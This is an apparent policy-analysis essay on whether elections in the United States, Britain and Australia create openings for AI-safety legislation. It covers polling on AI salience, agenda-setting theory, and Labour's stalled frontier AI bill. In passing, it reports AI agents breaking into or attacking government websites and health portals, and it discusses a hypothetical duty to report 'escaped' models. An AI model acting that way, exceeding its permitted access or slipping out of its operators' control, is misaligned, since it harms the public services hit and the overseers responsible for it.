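Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the election was about data centers, citing the exit polls and the landslide votes against them in local ballot measures. In an NBC poll in October, only 3% of respondents named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, but Reason points out that nobody would have named them in 2024. It also argues that anger about data centers feeds anger about prices, the top concern in the same poll. Lundry uses much the same evidence to argue that the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of the problem voters could see and vote against.

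The two disagree mainly about how to classify a voter who opposes a data center because of her power bill. The classification matters to a campaign on AI risk because cheaper electricity might fully satisfy her.

Neither kind of question shows whether the issue changed anyone's vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, which matches NBC's figure. American networks have usually shared a single exit poll, so the two figures may not be independent. CBS News adds that most Republicans opposed a data center in their community but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A Democrat who would have voted Democratic anyway could still truthfully call data centers a major factor.

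Navigator, a progressive polling project, surveyed 3,000 midterm voters. *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports that they preferred the progressive position on AI to the conservative one by double digits. But when the same voters picked the five issues that most affected their vote, 60% chose inflation and the cost of living. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) lists five other issues that at least 30% chose, and these do not include AI. They are jobs, health care, Social Security and Medicare, corruption, and immigration.

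Familiar issues also led Gallup's October 29 list: the economy, health care and the Iran war. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. Voters who are angry with the party in power may rate almost everything higher, so a high rating for AI among Democrats would not by itself show much concern about AI.

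After the election, YouGov asked several questions that are easy to confuse. On November 4–6, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 3,166 registered voters for the most important factor in their vote. On November 20–23, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,623 citizens for the most important issue and, separately, why Democrats had won control of Congress. That last question measures people's theories about other voters, since someone who cares only about abortion can still think Democrats won because of gas prices. Lundry reports that inflation has led YouGov's tracking of the important-issue question since 2022. On election eve it was 19 points ahead of jobs and the economy.

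The order of the questions matters too. In the late November tables, the question about the most important issue comes second, before anything that might remind people of AI. The question about whether AI is advancing too quickly comes 39th, straight after several about technology outages and cyberattacks. Respondents who have just been asked about cyberattacks may well give a more worried answer about AI.

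Voters may support action by Congress on AI even if the issue is a low priority for them. Buchanan also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A senator could reasonably conclude that voting for the imaginary law on escaped models would be popular, and that ignoring it would lose few votes.

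### Is AI becoming more important to voters?

The share of Americans who named AI as a policy priority for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 16% in September 2026, according to Boudreau. Navigator usually samples about 1,000 registered voters, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the increase. More people still named inflation (60%), jobs (44%) and health care (38%).

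Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic data analyst David Shor, found a similar pattern in the spring of 2026. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, but Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that it had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue. It already ranked above guns, climate change and abortion. Politicians pay close attention to guns and abortion because some voters choose candidates on those issues alone and powerful organizations represent those voters. AI may have overtaken both issues in average importance while having far fewer single-issue voters.

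Opposition to data centers has grown faster than the priority people give AI. Boudreau found that opposition to building one locally rose from 32% in December to 58% in September, and the share who strongly opposed it doubled to 36%. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. These trends don't measure fear of losing control of AI.

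### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI's growing use in daily life. In the median country 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. In the United States 50% were more concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in late 2024 and found that 72% would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations covered it, up from 62% two years earlier. As in the United States, this shows which side people take but not whether they would put AI ahead of the health service or the cost of living. The people BlueDot Impact interviewed thought few Britons would.

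Ipsos tests this in Britain by regularly asking people to name the most important issues facing the country without showing them a list, so respondents mention AI only if they think of it themselves. This is a harder test than any in the table above, and AI could score low on it even if the public strongly supports regulation.

### Who pays for polls

Organizations usually commission polls to help them persuade someone. A sponsor can get a helpful answer without falsifying anything, by choosing what to ask, which alternatives to offer and which results to publish.

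Morning Consult's *Voter Attitudes on AI Headed into 2026* (2025) reports that 73% of 1,800 registered voters thought data center projects should maximize job growth by using American-made materials. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, which represents manufacturers and steelworkers, wanted to know voters' views on this. Few people would probably object to the idea, so the result doesn't show much about whether voters had thought about it before the pollster asked.

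Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, commissioned a post-election survey from Hart Research. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that voters in battleground districts said, by 56% to 20%, that Trump and the Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people. Data centers had a net rating of minus 41, while solar energy had a net rating of plus 53. Climate Power then used the survey to urge Democrats in Congress to make new data centers run on new clean energy. Voters may well agree with that policy, but the group chose questions that led towards it.

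Blue Rose Research made people choose between two statements about jobs. One supported helping American workers who lose their jobs to AI. The other supported incentives for technology companies to outcompete the rest of the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Nearly 60% chose the statement about helping workers. The second statement would probably have done better without the clause about profit and lost jobs, though that clause arguably makes an actual trade-off explicit.

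Safety groups also ask survey questions that leave out the downsides of their position. The Future of Life Institute published a survey of US adults in October 2025 in which 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Few people will argue for building something before it is safe, so the result would be more informative if the question had also mentioned a downside of waiting, such as slower medical research or a lead for China.

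Pollsters could find almost any level of support for the law on escaped models, depending on how they worded the question. A safety group might ask whether companies should have to tell the government within three days when a dangerous AI system escapes their control. An industry group might ask whether Washington should give American companies new paperwork that their Chinese rivals do not face. Both questions would describe the same law, but most people would probably support it when asked the first and oppose it when asked the second.

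A sponsor's interest in the result is a reason to read a poll's questionnaire carefully, but sometimes the poll is sound. OpenAI's money paid for the most informative experiment on wording in the campaign. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly run the Fox News poll, which makes a slanted question less likely, although its 77% figure for urgency still needs to be compared with figures for other issues.

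### What a campaign should track

A campaign on AI risk should track how many voters choose AI when they can select up to five issues from a long list. The list should offer data centers as a separate option, and the question should come before the survey mentions either topic. The pollster should repeat the question every few months in exactly the same words.

Allowing five choices avoids the main faults of the other formats. A rating question can show AI at 56% even when most of those voters care more about several other things. A question that allows only one choice can leave too few responses to analyze for an issue that is still growing. In a sample of 1,000, 1% is only ten people, too few to compare Democrats with Republicans or to detect a modest rise. Navigator's question, which also lets people name more than one priority, showed the growth from 7% to 16%.

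This measure also most closely matches the choice lawmakers face. They have limited time and can push only a few bills, and public opinion seems to influence them more on issues voters consider important. Support for regulation has less room to grow, because majorities in both parties already say the government has done too little.

The pollster should also ask everyone who picks AI what worries them most about it, and let them answer in their own words. Some will mention jobs or their children's schoolwork. The number who mention losing control of AI, or someone using it to cause a catastrophe, is the best available estimate of how many voters already care about AI risk itself.

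## Why would an election open a chance to act?

An issue can take years to become a priority for voters. Many advocates think an election offers a faster route, because new officeholders can move a proposal onto the decision agenda within months even if few voters were thinking about it. They usually base this argument on Kingdon's model of how governments come to act. Research supports parts of the argument, but in the most direct test, elections barely changed which subjects governments attended to.

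### How problems, proposals and politics come together

Kingdon wanted to know why officials take up some subjects and neglect others. He drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, according to SuperSummary's guide to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He also built on Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen's 1972 "garbage can" model, which describes organizations as places where people start with a solution and look for a problem as often as the reverse.

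As Signé explains, Kingdon divided political life into three "streams". The problem stream holds the conditions that officials have come to believe government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream includes who holds office, which groups are pressing those officeholders, and what officials think the national mood is.

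These streams mostly develop separately. An AI model could escape its operators' control whether or not anyone has drafted a law on reporting escapes, and voters may meanwhile choose their senator because of grocery prices. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three streams, giving a proposal an unusually good chance of becoming law. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. Some are well-known lobbyists or politicians, and others are academics or aides unknown to the public.

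Elections mainly affect the politics stream, by replacing some officials and giving the rest a new idea of what voters want. They affect the problem stream indirectly, by changing who decides whether AI's dangers are the government's responsibility. The policy stream changes least, because parties publish promises during a campaign, but an election doesn't produce the details that policies need, such as a workable definition of "escape".

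A finished proposal is usually more useful than a new one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, and that most windows of opportunity close before anyone has used them. Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* describes how advocates can develop a proposal, wait for the right problem to come along and attach the proposal to it. Proposals do better if they look technically feasible and affordable, fit the values of those deciding, and appeal to the public. Nobody has had time to check whether a new idea meets these conditions.

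Suppose a group has drafted a law on reporting escaped AI models. It has already settled which agency would receive the reports, and two AI companies are on record saying that three days is enough time to file one. The group can give its draft to a new committee chair in January. Another group that starts writing a better law in January may not have a draft ready until summer.

A policy window can also close because advocates disagree. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists reasons from Kingdon that windows close, including a crisis passing, a key official leaving, and no single alternative emerging. BlueDot Impact's interviewees described British safety groups making incompatible demands, which creates this last risk.

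### New members and new committee chairs

A new senator can support AI regulation without having to explain a change of mind, unlike one who has voted against it three times. The political scientist Keith Poole reported in 2007 that members of Congress tend to keep the same ideological position throughout their careers, so persuading them early could affect their votes for decades. Poole was measuring general ideology, though, and a position on AI may be easier to change. New members also have the least power, and those whom an AI super PAC helped or attacked in 2026 may have already made up their minds.

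New committee chairs matter sooner. Chairs largely decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. The majority party in each house of Congress holds all of that house's committee chairs, so they all change at once when the other party wins control.

A new committee chair can get a bill through a committee that used to block it, but has little influence over the other chamber. After the 2008 election, House Democrats voted 137 to 122 to replace John Dingell, a longtime defender of the car industry, with Henry Waxman as chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee. Seven months later the House passed Waxman's bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, 219 to 212. The Senate never voted on it, although Democrats held close to 60 seats there.

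### Do parties keep their promises?

In 31 of 33 countries in an international survey from the 2000s, more respondents disagreed than agreed that elected politicians try to keep their promises. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) checked this view against 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries. The final version (Thomson and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 20,000 pledges.

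The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later determine whether the party had kept it. "We support fair treatment for all" fails this test, and so would a promise to make AI safe. The British Labour Party's 2024 promise of binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models would probably pass. The researchers then checked laws, budgets and other records to see whether parties had kept their pledges. When seven of them independently judged the same 40 pledges, pairs agreed 93% of the time on average.

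Parties that entered government at least partly kept 59% of their pledges. That figure includes promises to leave something unchanged, which governments kept 89% of the time. Without those promises, the figure is about 56%, which is the better guide for anyone seeking a new law.

British governments, all of them single-party majorities in this sample, kept 86% of their pledges. Parties in coalitions kept a much smaller share. In the researchers' statistical model, a pledge with an 80% chance of being kept under a single-party majority has about a 58% chance under a majority coalition. In the United States, the president's party kept more of its pledges than parties in most coalition systems, but fewer than governing parties in countries where one party usually governs alone. The party without the presidency also had a fairly high share of its pledges fulfilled, and it controlled Congress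 in most of the periods studied.

These encouraging figures do not show that promises cause governments to act. Parties may mostly promise what is easy or what they already intend to do. "At least partly" is also a generous standard. If a party promised to cut a tax from 20% to 15% but cut it only to 17.5%, the researchers would count the pledge as partly kept. If a government promised a three-day deadline for reporting escaped models but enacted a thirty-day one, that pledge would probably count as partly kept too.

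Even so, campaigners should ask parties for specific promises, because voters can't check whether a vague one was kept. According to the American Journal of Political Science's summary of the study (2017), people who distrust parties in general can often judge accurately whether a particular promise was kept.

### When Congress believes that voters have spoken

A mandate is the belief that an election result shows voters want a particular policy. Political scientists have long doubted that results can show this, because a voter choosing between two candidates cannot express a view on dozens of issues. But politicians may act on the belief even if it is false. In 1981 the Democratic Speaker of the House, Tip O'Neill, said that Ronald Reagan had won no mandate but that Congress was behaving as though he had.

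Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson studied where this belief comes from. According to Good Authority, a political science site, they searched post-election stories from 1960 to 1996 in two leading newspapers and two news agencies for claims that the winners had a mandate. Journalists broadly agreed that there was a mandate after only three of those elections (1964, 1980 and 1994). In each, one party had won by an unusually large and surprising margin.

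The effect on Congress does not last long. In *Congressional Response to Mandate Elections* (2003), Peterson, Grossback and colleagues argued that members who believe an election delivered a mandate depart from their normal voting patterns. In *Electoral Mandates in American Politics* (2007), Grossback, Peterson and Stimson found bursts of unusual activity that "run for some months and then cease", and credited them with some of the most important changes in American public policy. If they are right, a campaign that spends the first spring after an election writing its bill may miss most of the opportunity.

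Grossback, Peterson and Stimson (2005), in *Comparing Competing Theories on the Causes of Mandate Perceptions*, studied all 20 national elections from 1960 to 1998. They classified votes in Congress as liberal or conservative to establish how each member usually voted, then counted the members whose votes early in the session were well away from their own norm, in the direction of the winning party. All else equal, about 19 more members shifted when a chamber of Congress changed hands, and about 36 more when the winning party gained roughly 45 extra seats. A president's claim to a mandate seemed to matter less than these signs that voters had moved.

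Midterms can also have this effect. In the study, an average of 147 members shifted after midterms and 113 after presidential elections.

Those counts also raise doubts about the theory. After 1964, one of the three elections that journalists agreed had produced a mandate, 78 members shifted, far below the overall average of 130. After the 1982 midterms, when journalists reached no such agreement, 257 shifted, as many as after Reagan's victory in 1980. The researchers expected other reasons for shifting to be random and cancel out, but these figures suggest they do not always do so. The full model also uses nine explanatory variables for only 20 elections, so the estimates of 19 and 36 members are much less certain than they look.

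Members of Congress do not all respond to an election in the same way. *Members of Congress Respond* (Grossback, Peterson and Stimson, 2006) describes Claude Pepper and Dante Fascell, Democrats from neighboring Florida districts who voted together 92% of the time in 1980. Reagan won 55% of the vote in both districts that year, but the two men voted differently on his budget the following May. The 2005 study found that members whose own winning margin had shrunk were more likely to shift, but that national results generally mattered more.

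A bigger problem for AI campaigners is that this research measures movement to the left or right. Members who think voters want a more liberal government may change their votes on taxes and spending without reconsidering AI. An election would help the law on escaped models only if members saw the law as part of what voters had asked for. That is hard to argue when so few voters named AI as their top issue.

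### Honeymoons and the legislative calendar

New presidents supposedly enjoy a "honeymoon", when Congress gives them more of what they want. Dominguez (2002), in *The President's Honeymoon with Congress*, tested this with votes on which the president had taken a public position. Six presidents from John F. Kennedy to Bill Clinton won an average of 86% of these votes in their first hundred days, 79% in the second hundred and 70% in the third.

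Dominguez then compared the same months, from late January to the end of April, across all years from 1961 to 2001. The advantage appeared almost entirely where the other party controlled the chamber:

| Who controlled the chamber | President's first year | Other years |
|---|---|---|
| President's party | 89% | 86% |
| Other party | 83% | 52% |

However, presidents can win votes in Congress without passing major laws. Reagan's perfect early score in the House came from just two votes. Congress eventually enacted only 6.6% of the proposals that presidents made in their first hundred days, though that was higher than the 2.3% for proposals made in the same months of other years. Congress also passed more of its most important laws in the second year of its two-year term than in the first, perhaps because writing them and building support takes time.

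Other scholars are more skeptical. Pacific Standard's *Congratulations, Obama. Here’s Your Decay Curve* describes a 2001 study in which John Frendreis and colleagues used data from 1897 to 1995 to compare how many laws Congress passed in the first hundred days after inaugurations and after midterms. The difference was small, with a couple of exceptions. Richard Neustadt, who advised three presidents, thought honeymoons had little effect on legislation, because goodwill faded after about six months and Congress settled most controversial bills later. He also warned that new presidents make serious mistakes when they hurry.

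A midterm election does not produce a new president, so AI campaigners cannot expect a honeymoon after one. They may still have a reason to move early, because legislative time is limited and others will claim it. Dominguez found that presidents in their first year sent Congress an average of 82 proposals in the first hundred days, 51 in the second hundred and 43 in the third. Recorded votes in Congress rose over the same periods, from 63 to 149 and then 184. Politicians therefore compete for a place on the agenda in spring, before most of the voting.

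But even in years without an inauguration, presidents made most of their proposals in the spring. A campaign that misses the first spring after an election can try again a year later, although by then any sense of a mandate will probably be gone and the next election will be closer.

A place on the list doesn't guarantee action either. Dutch coalition parties negotiate a detailed program before they take office, but Timmermans and Breeman note in *The Dynamics of Political Agendas in Coalition Governments* that these agreements plan for more than the legislature has room for. In *Executive Policy Agenda Drift in Coalition Governance*, Breeman, Timmermans and colleagues found that the agreements poorly matched the government's later annual speeches.

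### The strongest evidence against the election argument

If elections really reset the agenda, governments should talk about different subjects afterward. Mortensen, Green-Pedersen and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Government Agendas*, tested this with the annual speeches in which British, Dutch and Danish governments set out their plans. The speeches ran from 1945 to 2006 in Britain and the Netherlands, and from 1953 in Denmark. The researchers sorted the sentences into 19 topics and measured how much each speech overlapped with the previous year's:

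*overlap = 100 − ½ × (sum of the changes in each topic's share, in percentage points)*

For example, suppose three topics take up 40%, 15% and 45% of one speech, and 50%, 20% and 30% of the next. The changes of 10, 5 and 15 points add up to 30, and subtracting half of that from 100 gives an overlap of 85. The scale runs from 0 for completely different agendas to 100 for identical ones.

The average overlap was 75.0 in the first speech after an election and 76.0 in other years, a difference that chance could easily explain. When power passed between left and right, the average was 73.6. Britain had the largest drop after such a change, from 76.0 to 71.3, but even that drop was not statistically significant.

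Agendas did change a great deal over longer periods. The economy took up a third of the new Danish right-wing government's speech in 1982, but it was one of many important topics when the right returned to power two decades later. Attention to health care rose sharply in all three countries in the early 1990s, whichever party governed. Mortensen and colleagues conclude that governments respond mainly to problems they cannot avoid, because voters hold governments responsible for those problems regardless of who caused them.

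This is strong evidence against elections remaking the whole agenda, but weaker evidence about a single law. AI would fall under "space, science, technology and communications", and a promise to regulate it might be one sentence in a long speech, which would hardly affect the score. The score also doesn't measure what governments plan to do about a topic. One government could promise to regulate AI and the next could promise to deregulate it, and their overlap on that topic would still be perfect.

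### Incidents instead of elections

If problems drive agendas, a serious AI incident may matter more than any election. Kingdon used the term focusing event for a sudden, visible incident that draws attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland found in 1998 that such events do not automatically open a policy window. As Signé summarizes his work, much depends on whether the public already cares, the cause is clear and organized groups are ready to act.

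The Exxon Valdez oil spill fits this account well. When the tanker ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, with no national election in between. Lawmakers could act because they already had bills to work from.

Public interest in AI regulation also seems to follow events. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined how often people searched online for "AI regulation". Searches stayed near zero through the open letters of 2023 and Britain's AI Safety Summit, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Britain and the United States both held national elections while searches were still near zero. Searches are a crude measure of public concern, but the elections do not seem to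 have affected them much.

The attention that incidents attract tends to fade. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public does not.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that someone can fix it.
3. They learn how much a solution would cost, and who would have to give something up.
4. They become discouraged or bored.
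5. The issue drops out of view, but any agencies and laws created in the meantime usually survive.

Downs thought public attention surges and then fades mostly for problems that do not hurt most people every day, and whose causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority. The risk of losing control of AI meets both conditions. Public attention to it surged after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Downs would have expected that surge to fade. Campaigners would then do best to seek something lasting, such as an agency with a legal duty to collect reports of escaped models.

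Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a broader explanation in 1993, called punctuated equilibrium. Officials cannot consider every issue at once, so they ignore most of them, and policy stays much the same for long periods before changing quickly and dramatically (*Punctuated Equilibrium*). *When do new issues appear* (Van Assche, 2011) notes that researchers have found this pattern in the agendas of British and Dutch governments. During the stable periods, a small group often has a "policy monopoly", controlling both how people understand an issue and who makes decisions about it. The monopoly breaks when outsiders gain access to the places where officials decide.

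An election can give outsiders that access, but so can a lawsuit, a scandal or a state legislature. In Baumgartner and Jones's best-known example, supporters of American nuclear power had lost control of policy before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so people can credit a famous incident with a change that was already well under way.

Campaigners need a finished proposal for a law whether elections or incidents matter most, but the answer affects how they should divide their money and staff. A group should spend heavily in the months after an election if elections matter most, and keep enough in reserve to act at any time if incidents do. Evidence from government speeches and the history of oil-spill law favors keeping a reserve, though an election is easier to plan for than an accident because its date is known.

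### When the argument holds, and who else can use it

The case for acting after an election is strongest when a single party controls every vote a law needs and has promised something specific. A surprising, one-sided result helps if politicians think the issue contributed to it. It also helps if a new committee chair replaces one who blocked the bill. Britain after a landslide comes closest to these conditions.

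An election opens a much weaker chance to act when different parties control different parts of government. A party that wins Congress at a midterm can start hearings as soon as it takes over, but to pass a law it still needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Advocates might then reasonably aim for hearings, a draft bill with wide support and public commitments, and hope that an incident or the next election brings the missing votes.

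Opponents of regulation can use the same window. New members and new chairs are as open to AI companies as to safety groups, and the companies have more lobbyists. Khanal and colleagues, whose work Signé describes, call big technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they influence all three of Kingdon's streams. The companies draw attention to some problems rather than others, offer their own products as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. According to Khanal and colleagues, this influence increasingly lets the companies bring the streams together without waiting for a window.

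Opponents can also dispute what the election meant. Barack Obama won 53% of the vote in 2008 after promising affordable health care for everyone. History News Network's *The Elusive Mandate for Republicans* notes that Republicans fiercely contested his mandate and gained politically even though they failed to stop the health care law. Winners who act boldly may also lose support later. *A Thermostatic Model of Congressional Elections* finds that since 1948 voters have tended to turn against parties that push policy further to the left or right. A narrow duty to report escaped AI models might avoid this reaction, since it is neither left-wing nor right-wing, but a bill that bundled it with a party's other plans for AI might not.

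The industry also has a proposal ready for a national rulebook that would override state laws. A chair who wants to pass some kind of AI law could offer safety groups a federal duty to report escapes in exchange for accepting that override. The groups would then have to decide quickly whether the duty is worth losing laws such as New York's RAISE Act. They would bargain better if they had agreed on an answer before the new chair took over.

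## What came of AI promises after elections in Britain and Australia?

Britain's Labour Party promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but it had not published a bill twenty-nine months after winning the July 2024 election. Labour had been well placed to pass such a law. It won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, and earlier British governments with single-party majorities had kept 86% of their pledges.

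Australia's Labor government went into the May 2025 election with its own detailed proposal for compulsory AI rules. It won by a wide margin and dropped the proposal seven months later. By November 2026, the government was planning an AI regulator with the power to punish companies, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal.

### Labour's promise, 2024 to mid-2026

On July 17, 2024, King Charles read out a speech, written by ministers, on the new government's plans for the parliamentary session. Newspapers had predicted that the list of bills published with it would include one on AI. The king said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, and none of the roughly 40 bills on the list would do this. So within two weeks of the election, AI had reached the government agenda but not the decision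 agenda.

That November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that the law would come in 2025. It would make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and turn the government's AI Safety Institute into an independent body.

The plan began to slip in early 2025. In January the government agreed to take forward all 50 recommendations of its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which covered areas such as data centers, computing power and the use of AI in public services. In February it declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration and renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute (AISI). That month the Guardian reported that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas but were holding it back, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright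 as well as safety, which could not be ready before the next parliamentary session.

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. The next session of Parliament opened on May 13, 2026, and Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* that the King's Speech had again left out AI legislation. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), ministers had chosen to put AI into bills on other subjects. One of these, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would let companies test new products, including AI, in controlled "sandboxes".

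Labour did keep the other half of its promise, which was to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes (fake images of real people). Parliament made this a crime in a data law in June 2025, and ministers brought the offense into force early in 2026, after users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had generated sexualized images of women and children. Unlike binding rules for frontier developers, the ban needed only a few clauses in a bill already going through Parliament, protected identifiable victims and put no investment at risk.

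### A new prime minister and a run of incidents

Labour did badly in local and regional elections in May 2026, and that summer Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister without a general election. Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the Cabinet. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and reports followed that American companies' AI agents had attacked government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes how these events built up pressure on Burnham's government to legislate.

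Narayan resisted at first, telling an audience at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because nobody could build superintelligence in Britain. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centers, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is not a ban on training.

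By October 12 Narayan had changed his tone, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He told Parliament the same day, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that the government was considering how to deal with loss of control through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had already reached the House of Lords. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said this could include ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

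A week later ministers proposed an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations and a consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as going much further, giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, Labour could deliver a good part of its 2024 promise through a bill about something else, though that would depend on regulations that nobody has yet written.

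The bill also requires organizations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. This resembles the imaginary law on escaped models, but the government says the bill's rules cover essential services, data centers and IT providers. A hospital might have to report an attack by an escaped model even if the company that lost control of the model did not.

Members of Parliament wanted more. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, and on November 18 a Commons committee chaired by Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The gaps identified in *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) include no mandatory incident reporting, no legal right for the government to examine models, and no power to halt a release.

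On November 30 Burnham told the chairs of the Commons committees that AI was approaching a tipping point. He read from a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them. He said public and private organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). One recent attack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits.

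Burnham announced that he will chair a Cabinet committee on AI and set out four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" based on them in November 2027 (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). When the committee chairs asked about a British AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government had no timetable for a bill. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought that Burnham's own timeline could shift dramatically, given how his first four months in office had gone.

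Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law. He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). MI6's chief had just said that independent tests before release should become normal practice, but Reynolds also opposed making them a legal duty.

### Why a large majority was not enough

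Changes of minister are the weakest explanation. The bill slipped repeatedly while Kyle held the same post, from July 2024 until September 2025. Later changes probably delayed the bill by some months, since a new minister has to learn the subject and may have no attachment to a predecessor's bill. But no frontier law followed even after Burnham's arrival raised AI's standing in government.

Pressure from the United States came too late to explain why ministers first left AI off the list of bills in July 2024, when Donald Trump had not yet been reelected. It explains more from early 2025 onward. In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement, and American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it. The United States put the agreement on hold that December in a wider trade dispute. A minister considering new duties for American AI companies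 would have had reason to worry about how Washington would respond.

Economic priorities fit the whole period better. Labour's manifesto put its promise about frontier AI in the chapter on economic growth, alongside promises to help the industry expand. According to DLA Piper's *Westminster Watch* (2026), the government's 35 bills that year emphasized economic security, housing and infrastructure, and reform of the state.

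Labour's wish for growth did not stop it from passing other laws that companies disliked. It introduced its Employment Rights Bill within 100 days of taking office and passed it in December 2025, over the objections of business groups. Trade unions, which help to fund the party, had wanted that law for years and would have noticed at once if ministers had dropped it. No comparable group was pressing for the frontier AI bill, and AI was apparently a low priority for most Britons, so ministers could delay the bill with almost no political risk. This lack of pressure seems to be why ministers could put growth and American goodwill ahead of the bill in 2024 and 2025.

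The public did care about one part of AI policy, copyright, and that probably slowed the frontier bill further. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned hard in 2025 against plans to let AI companies train on their work unless rights holders opted out. Kyle responded by promising a larger bill that would also settle copyright. The frontier bill, a narrow measure covering a handful of companies, then had to wait for a bitter dispute to be resolved.

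Whether lobbying by AI companies stopped the bill is harder to test, because much of it happens in private, and nobody has yet published evidence that it did. Ministers did talk to the companies, and signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. But the industry did not uniformly oppose the law. When BusinessCloud collected reactions to Labour's plan, Marc Warner, who ran the British AI company Faculty, called tighter rules for frontier systems sensible but warned against overreach. In November 2026, Burnham told MPs that some people in the AI labs themselves thought governments needed to intervene.

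The companies may have had influence without lobbying. AISI examines unreleased models because American companies let it, and Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers had been working with the companies and the US government to keep that access. According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026), Reynolds feared that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed a law, and officials feared that AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator were created. Culpepper's work on business power suggests that attention from voters should weaken companies' influence, but that attention cannot do much if officials believe that the companies, or Washington, can withdraw something Britain needs.

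Byrne's committee drew the opposite conclusion from the fact that access is voluntary. It argued that nothing guarantees that AISI will see a model before release, or that a company will act when AISI thinks the model is unsafe. Byrne added that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The European Union has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the main American companies still sell there, although they have released some products late. This is evidence against Reynolds' fear that customers would lose the models. It is weaker evidence about whether AISI would keep its access, since a company could keep selling in Britain while sending its unreleased models to someone else for testing.

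Low salience and the pursuit of growth therefore explain the delays of 2024 and 2025 fairly well, but not the refusal of December 2026, when the prime minister was calling the situation dangerous. Fear of losing access fits that refusal better, and it is the reason ministers gave.

### Australia drops its guardrails

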